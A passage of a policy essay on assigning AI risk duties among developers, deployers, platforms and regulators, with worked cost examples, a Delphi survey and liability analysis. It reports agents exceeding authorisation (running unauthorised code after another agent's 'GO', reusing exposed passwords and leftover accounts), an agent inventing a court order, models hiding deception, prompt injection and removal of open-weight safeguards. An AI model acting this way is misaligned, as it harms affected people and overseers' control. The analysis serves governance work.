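Users can also alter the model. Removing its refusals takes far less computation than the Commission's suggested threshold for becoming a new provider. The original developer then no longer controls the altered model, the person who altered it falls below the threshold, and the authority's test results no longer apply because the safeguards it tested have been removed.

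For dangerous capabilities, the best opportunity to act is before release. According to Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU*, EU guidance on reducing systemic risk already mentions staged access, access only through the developer's own service, and limits on publishing a model's parameters. The drawback is that these measures restrict open-weight models, which let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers and let researchers examine a model directly. An authority should demand them only when it has evidence of a hazard that deployers can't control.

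After release, the sites that distribute open-weight models could remove a dangerous version and warn the people who downloaded it. The warning would help a hospital that wants to know about the flaw, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from keeping the copy they downloaded. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its summer agents soon, so power companies, banks and software projects will need defences that work no matter who runs the model.

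### Effects across many deployments

A bank can monitor its own payments agent and still not see how that agent interacts with other organisations' agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., November 2026) simulated four settings in which people shared resources. Groups ended up worse off when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. An agent that does what its user wants can therefore contribute to a bad result for the group, and neither testing the model nor checking the user's log would reveal a fault. The simulations don't show how large the effect would be in a real market.

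In the summer's incidents, agents worked together without anyone intending it. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, but one could find an exposed password and others could use it. Some became more willing to do harm. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board, although that agent had no authority to approve anything. Others read the board and refused to take part. At AISI, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

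The organisations that ran those agents could at least have seen all of them. If agents from a bank, a supplier and a software firm cooperated through a public website, each organisation would have only part of the evidence. Testing agents one at a time may not help much either. Zhao and colleagues found that tests in which each agent started with a clean workspace did not accurately predict what happened when agents shared one. The operators of shared platforms, such as payment networks, marketplaces and sites for publishing software, are best placed to control these risks because they can see traffic from many agents and limit or block it. No general AI law makes them responsible for doing so.

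A model that many deployers use can also fail for all of them at once. Suppose that 1,000 banks each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that stops their payments. If the failures are independent, about ten banks will have one each year, and the chance of more than 30 having one in the same year is below one in a million. If all the banks use the same model and its failure is the only cause, the average is still ten per year, but each year there is a 99% chance that no bank is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 stop payments together. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so it has no reason to spend more on preventing the shared failure.

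An authority could test for the shared fault, but it would also need to know how many organisations rely on the model. Finance is ahead of other sectors because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and lets supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly. But a financial supervisor can't see how many hospitals use the same model, so a national authority would have to combine figures from different sectors.

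Small influences on many people are harder to detect. Suppose that 20 million voters use an assistant whose answers slightly favour one candidate, and that this changes one vote in 200. That would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, and hardly any user would have noticed anything odd. A trial would need to detect a shift in support from, say, 50% to 50.5%. The number of people needed in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, is

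n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.505 × 0.495) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 157,000.

An authority might find the slant in the answers much more easily, by comparing what the model writes about each candidate, but it still wouldn't know whether the slant changed any votes. The EU's code of practice already asks developers of the most advanced models to assess harmful manipulation. But only the company running the assistant has enough users to measure such small effects, and it may prefer not to know. Election authorities and independent researchers could use the company's data if the law gave them access and properly protected users' privacy.

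### Small deployers and private users

A dental practice with five employees can buy the same agent as a bank with 1,000. If reviewing the agent's logs takes ten hours a week, that is 5% of the practice's working time but only 0.025% of the bank's. Round-the-clock supervision is even harder for a small firm. To copy OpenAI's 30-minute rule with somebody always on shift, it would have to cover 168 hours a week, which takes more than four full-time employees at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

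The practice has duties under data protection law and perhaps under the AI Act, but it can't perform all of them well. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published free, practical advice on deploying agents, as Narayan notes, but a firm needs someone who can follow it. An inspection by the regulator might find the faults, but the practice would still need somebody to correct them.

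The vendor is usually better placed than the practice to limit these risks. It could sell the agent with narrow permissions, a low payment limit and separate logs already switched on, and watch for unusual behaviour across all its customers. The practice would still have to decide what the agent is for and who answers when the vendor calls. If it can't do that, it shouldn't give the agent access to patients' records or the practice's bank account. Large deployers may reasonably want to change the vendor's settings, so the safest defaults need not be mandatory for everyone.

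The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out private users. Suppose a student gives an agent access to her email and tells it to get her deposit back from a landlord. The agent threatens the landlord with an invented court order. The student has no duty under the Act to supervise the agent or keep a log, and the landlord may not know that software wrote the message. A tester might have found that the model tends to invent legal threats, but would not have known about the student's dispute.

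The supplier still has its duties. The European Commission's help desk for the Act says that agents aren't a separate legal category and that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. Ordinary law also applies to the student, and a landlord who lost money could try to sue her. But expecting every private user to run the bank's controls would be unreasonable, and a duty to do so would be impossible to enforce. The company that hosts the agent could require confirmation before the agent sends a legal threat or spends money, and consumer regulators could check that the company does this. If a student runs an open-weight model on her own computer, there is no hosting company, so the email provider might be the only company able to notice a large number of such messages.

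### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

The AI Office sent its first requests to providers around the world, according to Constantin, but it has much less influence over a company with no European business.

The AI Act applies to some activity abroad if someone uses an AI system's output in the EU. Pistillo's example is a developer that runs an internal research system overseas and sends the results to its European staff. It is doubtful whether this rule would cover an agent that escaped from a test overseas and broke into a hospital in Lyon, since the hospital didn't use the output in any ordinary sense. Even if a court decided that it did, the Commission would have to collect the fine from a company with no European assets.

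The hospital's regulators could act only on its defences. They could ask whether it had installed its security updates, but they couldn't make the foreign developer contain its tests. Narayan calls these risks inherently transnational and says no country can deal with them alone. The country where the developer works is best able to prevent an incident, but the harm may fall on another country. The September interruption to British testing also showed that a developer's home government may obstruct other countries' testers.

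Jurisdiction is a smaller problem for ordinary business use. If a European bank wants a payments agent from an uncooperative foreign developer, the bank's European supervisor can still ask for evidence that the agent is safe enough, and tell the bank not to use it if the developer won't supply any. This way, deployers could put pressure on developers that no European authority can fine. The bank might end up with a worse or more expensive product, and its supervisor should take that into account.

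Commercial pressure has no effect on a developer that isn't looking for customers, or on someone who alters an open-weight model and publishes it anonymously. The developer's home government could still act, and other countries could offer that government test results and incident reports in return for the same. When a model is published anonymously, investigators may never learn which country to ask for help. They would have to treat the model much like malicious software of unknown origin, by warning likely targets, fixing the flaws it exploits and asking hosting companies to remove copies.

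## How to assign a risk and connect the two sides

Except when a model has no traceable developer, a government can usually find several organisations that could act on an AI risk, and it has to decide which of them must. It helps to ask who can see the risk, who can reduce it at the least cost, and who has a reason to act.

### Three tests

Seeing a risk means noticing it early enough to act on it. The hospital can see that nobody reads the letters its software ranks lowest, but only someone who runs thousands of tests can see that a model misreads one document in 5,000. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an organisation take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the value chain. They also count the opportunity to develop that capability, so a developer couldn't avoid a task by never looking for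 the problem. Their guidance is voluntary and mainly for developers.

The cost of reducing a risk includes what honest users lose when a model refuses their requests.

An organisation has a reason to act if it loses money, customers or its licence when something goes wrong. The bank therefore has more reason to prevent payments to fraudsters than late payments to suppliers.

The tests often point to different parties. When they do, cost should usually decide, because the law can make up for a lack of information or incentive but can't give a five-person dental practice the means to retrain a model. If the party that could act at the lowest cost lacks information, a regulator can require someone else to provide it. If that party lacks a reason to act, a fine or a claim for damages can give it one.

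### The cheapest cost avoider

The cost test comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. Banning cars would prevent all car crashes, but hardly anyone thinks that would be worth it. Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a type of accident most cheaply, pay for accidents of that type. That party will then prevent the accidents that cost more than preventing them would.

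Courts and regulators often don't know these costs. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested the easier question of who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the answer. For a hidden tendency in a model, that is usually the developer, which knows what retraining would involve. For a payment limit, it is the bank, which knows how much it can afford to lose and how much trouble a delayed payment causes.

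Looking for a single cheapest avoider works less well when both parties need to take care. At a level crossing, the train driver should sound the horn and the motorist should look. AI risks are often like this, because the developer can lower h, the rate at which the model goes wrong, and the deployer can lower b, the share of errors its checks miss.

### A worked example

Suppose planted instructions cause an expected $20 million in harm a year across all the businesses that use one model. Correcting the model costs $1 million and halves the harm. Controls at every deployer cost $2 million in total and cut the harm by 80%. The table shows, in millions of dollars, the cost of each measure plus the harm that remains. The last column shows the case where only half the deployers install the controls, for half the total cost.

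| Measure | Cost of the measure | Remaining harm | Total | Total if half the deployers comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model fix | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Deployer controls | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

If every deployer complies, deployers are clearly the cheapest cost avoiders, and the model fix adds a net benefit of only $1 million. If half comply, harm falls from $10 million to $2 million at those deployers but stays at $10 million at the other half. In that case, controls alone have a higher total cost than the fix alone, and adding the fix to the controls saves $5 million.

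For any share c of deployers that comply, the totals in millions are

controls alone: 20 − 14c

both measures: 11 − 6c.

Controls alone do better than the fix alone only if c is above 9/14, or about 64%. A regulator that can enforce just one measure therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how many deployers will comply. If it can require both, it doesn't need that estimate, because the combination has the lowest total at any level of compliance.

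This result assumes that the fix also halves the harm that gets past the controls. If the fix corrected only errors that the controls would have caught anyway, the total for both measures at full compliance would be $7 million, which is worse than controls alone. At half compliance it would be $9 million, still much better than $13 million. The fix would then protect only against careless deployers, and whether it is worth buying would depend on how many of them there are.

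Deployers might also take less care once they hear about the fix. If they all dropped their controls, the total would rise from $6 million to $11 million. An authority that announces a fix should therefore publish the remaining failure rate.

The example also shows why the third test matters. With 1,000 deployers of equal size, each would spend $2,000 on controls to prevent $16,000 of harm. If nine-tenths of that harm fell on suppliers, the deployer would save only $1,600 and might reasonably decide against the controls. The developer has even less incentive to act, because it would pay $1 million for a fix and get nothing back unless customers or courts rewarded it.

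### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, including who should deal with them. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

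The experts scored seven types of party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility as a combination of how far the party should lead efforts against the risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

| Party | Responsibility |
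|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Median of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Median of 4 to 5 for most risks |
| Deployers | Moderate to high for many risks |
| People affected by AI who may not use it | Median of 2 to 3 for most risks |

The experts agreed most about the extreme ratings and least about who was moderately responsible, so the study is less conclusive about deployers than about developers. In written comments, some experts argued for a higher rating for deployers. On privacy, one thought deployers were primarily responsible because they choose the supplier, decide how long to keep records, and control who has access. On security, another argued that the vulnerability is in the system rather than the model. A third suspected that colleagues were confusing the two roles, since companies such as OpenAI and Google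 both develop and deploy models, and can do some things as deployers that they can't do as developers. The researchers chose these comments partly because they were representative, but we can't tell from them how many experts agreed.

The experts rated users and affected people as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, reputational damage and regulation. Thompson, who also co-wrote the study, warns in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* of underinvestment where a party has high responsibility for a risk but low vulnerability to it. This is the same concern as in the third test.

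The same experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no further measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic measures, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. These figures are averages of the experts' opinions, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

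The study's main weakness as a guide to assigning duties is that it didn't cover which measures work or what they cost, so it can't be used to identify the cheapest cost avoider. It also used a single rating for both who could act and who should. Because each party got a separate score, two parties could both be "primarily responsible" for the same risk, and a legislator would still have to decide which of them should have the duty.

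The panel didn't represent the people who would carry out the duties. Only nine participants said they worked at frontier AI companies, compared with 102 at universities, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a deployer, funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the study's authors work there. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. They also consider the disagreement about responsibility largely normative, so more evidence wouldn't necessarily resolve it. The study is good evidence that specialists would object to leaving AI risks mainly to deployers, but weak evidence about any particular duty.

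### The case for putting most duties on developers

A developer can find faults that no customer would see and correct them once for everyone. A regulator can also supervise a few dozen developers far more easily than many thousands of deployers. One expert in the Delphi study compared developers to social media platforms, arguing that individuals are responsible for the falsehoods they share but the platform is the best place to intervene.

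Deployers may also be unable to judge what they are buying. Out-Law's *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* describes early findings that the British government reported in 2024 from a review of AI liability. The government said that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks they can't fully understand or mitigate, and that this may be discouraging adoption. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, as one of five approaches that Britain may need to combine. The others are targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

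A general duty to prevent harm would force developers to restrict every use they couldn't watch. A developer that had to pay whenever a referral letter went astray might stop selling to hospitals, even though a hospital could prevent most of the harm by having someone read the letters. Deployers would also take less care if somebody else always paid, which in the worked example could raise the total from $5 million to $11 million. The committee's duty would work better if it covered only harm that the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented through the model or its own service.

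### The case for putting them on deployers

Deployers profit from AI and can choose not to use it. They know the task, and a payment limit protects them even from undiscovered faults. Most already have a supervisor or inspector who understands their business.

Economists would add that duties on deployers can also improve models. In the worked example, each of the 1,000 deployers still faces $4,000 of harm after installing its controls, and the model fix would reduce this to $2,000. If deployers had to pay for all of the harm, each should be willing to pay up to $2,000 more for the corrected model. Together they would offer up to $2 million for a fix that costs $1 million, so the developer would make it even if no regulator required it.

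This argument has merit, but the market it describes works only if customers can tell a corrected model from an uncorrected one. The bank can't do this from its own logs, so duties on deployers would be more effective if an evaluation authority published comparable failure rates. Customers also need another supplier to turn to and enough money to pay for the harm they cause. No bank could pay for a pandemic. The market also fails when the customer is an attacker, who will pay more for an unsafe model.

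Another expert in the Delphi study compared AI with knives, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs. The comparison suits a model that writes emails, but not one that occasionally lies about its work, because a deployer may not be able to detect the lying as easily as a buyer can see how sharp a knife is.

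### Nine risks and who should handle them

The arguments for making developers responsible are strongest where the fault is hidden or the user is hostile, and those for making deployers responsible are strongest where harm depends on local choices. The table names a main duty-holder, who must act first, and a backup, who must limit the harm if that fails.

| Risk | Main duty-holder | Backup | Reason |
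|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Developer | Suppliers of dangerous materials; likely targets | Attackers ignore duties on deployers |
| Hidden tendency to deceive | Developer | Deployer, by limiting permissions | One correction reaches every customer |
| Planted instructions | Deployer of an agent that can act | Developer | A check on the action works whatever fooled the model |
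| Leaks of a company's records | Deployer | Vendor | The deployer decides what the system can read |
| Biased hiring | Employer | Vendor; equality regulator | The employer sets the cut-off and holds the records |
| Dangerous tests before release | Organisation running the test | Regulator with power to stop it | Nobody else can intervene in time |
| Changes to a hosted model | Developer | Deployer, by retesting | The developer knows first and can keep the old version available |
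| One model failing everywhere | Evaluation authority, with sector regulators | Deployers, by keeping a manual process | No single company sees the shared risk or gains by reducing it |
| Agents from different organisations interacting badly | Operator of the platform they share | The organisations running the agents | The platform sees traffic from all of them |

The entry for planted instructions is the most debatable because it assumes that deployers mostly comply, as banks under a financial supervisor probably would. For small firms such as the dental practice, the vendor should hold the duty instead. The evaluation authority holds a main duty in only one row. For the other risks, it or another regulator checks that the duty-holders do their work.

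Saeri and colleagues note that shared responsibility can create several layers of defence, or an "accountability sink" in which nobody is responsible. To avoid the second outcome, each party needs a specific task. For planted instructions, the developer could publish how often its model obeys them, and the bank could block payments to changed account numbers. Neither should be able to excuse its own failure by pointing to the other's. Britain has chosen the same rule for self-driving vehicles.

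### Conditions attached to a model

An evaluation authority usually has no power over deployers, but it can impose a condition on the developer, who passes it on to them. Suppose tests show that a model often obeys planted instructions. The authority could bar the developer from supplying it for agents that both read outside text and send money unless the customer's software checks account numbers. The developer would write this into its contracts and could enforce part of it technically, for example by refusing to prepare a payment until the customer's system confirms that the check is running. The hospital could go on using the model as before.

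This depends on the developer policing its paying customers, which it has little desire to do. A bank could send the confirmation without running the check, and the developer wouldn't know. If the bank gets the model through a vendor, the condition has to be in two contracts. The authority could make evasion riskier by telling the bank's supervisor about the condition, so that inspectors can check for compliance during visits they already make.

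A vague condition is worse than none, because the developer can cite "Ensure meaningful human oversight" after an accident, but the bank can't work out from it which controls to install. Even a precise condition can fail if ordinary staff can't keep it up, so the authority should ask for evidence that they can. Conditions on open-weight models can hardly be enforced.

### Notice of changes

A useful notice would state what the developer changed, give results for the old and new versions on the same tests, and give the date when the old version will become unavailable. It would also state whether the authority's published findings still apply.

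The deployer needs enough time to run tests of its own. For an 80% chance of detecting the earlier update's rise in h from 1% to 3%, the bank would have to try each version on about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 760

invoices with planted instructions. It receives only 240 a year, so learning from real invoices would take more than three years. With a prepared set of test invoices, the bank could finish in a day or two, so a month's notice would be ample. Small firms could rely on their vendor to run the test.

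A developer that updates its model every week could send customers 50 notices a year, and most customers would stop reading them. If the developer has to report only "significant" changes, it will be tempted to call most changes minor. A better rule would require a notice when results on an agreed set of tests move by more than an agreed amount. The developer might then train the model to do well on those tests, so the authority should keep some of the tests secret.

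Urgent security fixes can't wait a month. The developer should be able to install them at once and explain afterwards, but not to include other changes with them. Deployers, in turn, need to give notice when they use a model outside its permitted conditions, for instance by letting a drafting agent send payments itself.

### Incident reports in both directions

The developer and the authority learn what happens in use from deployers' reports. These reports should identify the version, what the system read, what it did, and which check stopped it, if any did. Warnings then have to reach everyone who uses the same version. Existing laws set reporting deadlines mainly for serious incidents, and mostly for developers.

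Near misses are a better source of early signs than serious incidents because they are more common. On the earlier figures, the bank's model acts on 2.4 planted instructions a year, and the bank's checks catch about nine in ten of the resulting actions. Across 1,000 similar banks, that makes 2,400 errors a year, of which 240 cause harm. If the banks reported only 6% of these, roughly the reporting rate for side effects of medicines, the authority would receive about 14 reports of harm a year, or 144 reports in total if it also asked for near misses. It could compare one model with another using 144 reports, but probably not using 14.

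Regulators have to agree on how to define near misses before anyone can count them. Thompson lists this as an open question, along with how to move beyond voluntary disclosures and media reports, and who should act when an incident occurs. For agents, a practical definition would be any action that would have caused harm if a check had not blocked it. Software could record most of these automatically.

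The system could still fail if deployers keep quiet. A bank may fear that its report will be used in a lawsuit or published in a newspaper. The law could stop claimants from using a promptly filed report as an admission of fault, but still let them use the underlying logs. Developers may be tempted to dismiss each report as a customer's mistake, so the authority should get a copy of every report. If the authority told 1,000 banks how to fool a model before the developer had fixed it, the method would probably leak to attackers. The authority should first tell banks what to switch off, and give the details later.

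The most likely failure is that nobody reads the reports. An authority with a few dozen evaluators could easily collect more reports than it can investigate, and deployers who never hear back will stop sending them.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a party pay for harm after it happens, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. In the worked example, if the developer always paid, deployers would have no financial reason to install controls and the total would be $11 million. If deployers always paid and couldn't tell a corrected model from an uncorrected one, the developer would have no financial reason to correct the model and the total would be $6 million. To reach $5 million, the law has to give the developer a reason to correct the model and deployers a reason to install controls.

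One rule that does so makes the deployer pay for harm if it neglected the required controls, and the developer pay otherwise. Each deployer then installs the controls, because they cost $2,000, much less than the harm it would otherwise have to pay for. The developer expects to pay for the remaining $4 million of harm, so it spends $1 million on the fix, which halves that amount. The rule works only if a court can find out whether the controls were running, which requires reliable logs and a clear list of what each party had to do.

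The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect in the referral tool delayed a patient's treatment, the patient might be able to claim from the vendor, and perhaps from the model's developer as the maker of a component. But the directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A supplier company that loses a payment has to rely on its contract with the bank or on ordinary negligence law.

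Nuclear law also puts victims first, by making it clear whom they can claim from. Under the main international conventions, only the operator of a power station is liable for an accident, even if the designer was at fault, and the operator must carry insurance up to a limit. But a designer who owes nothing has less reason to be careful. For AI, it would be better for the deployer to compensate the victim promptly and then recover the money from the developer if the model was to blame, much as British insurers will do for self-driving cars. Developers could undermine this with contract terms that cap what they owe at a few months' fees, so legislators would have to restrict such terms, at least for customers too small to negotiate.

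Liability also fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. A developer with $50 million in assets that risks causing $500 million of harm has a financial reason to prevent only a tenth of it. Compulsory insurance reduces this problem, because the insurer has to cover more of the loss and will want to know how the company operates. Suppose each wrong payment costs the bank $10,000. The bank should expect to lose $24,000 a year without a second approver and $2,400 with one. An insurer that knew this could charge the bank $21,600 less a year if it had a second approver.

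Insurers seldom know the risk so precisely. They set prices from past claims, and a model may be out of use before it has a claims history. Published test results and incident reports would help. Without them, an insurer may settle for a checklist that every applicant can pass.

Shared failures are harder to insure. In the earlier example, 1,000 banks each had a 1% chance a year of an AI failure. If each failure costs $1 million and the failures are independent, an insurer with $20 million available could pay every claim in almost any year. If all the banks use the same model and fail together, the insurer would need $1 billion, so it would probably exclude such failures or cap its payments. The government could cover losses above the cap, as Britain does for terrorism insurance, but it would have to charge developers and banks for the guarantee. Otherwise, taxpayers would pay for the risk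 and the companies would have no reason to reduce it.
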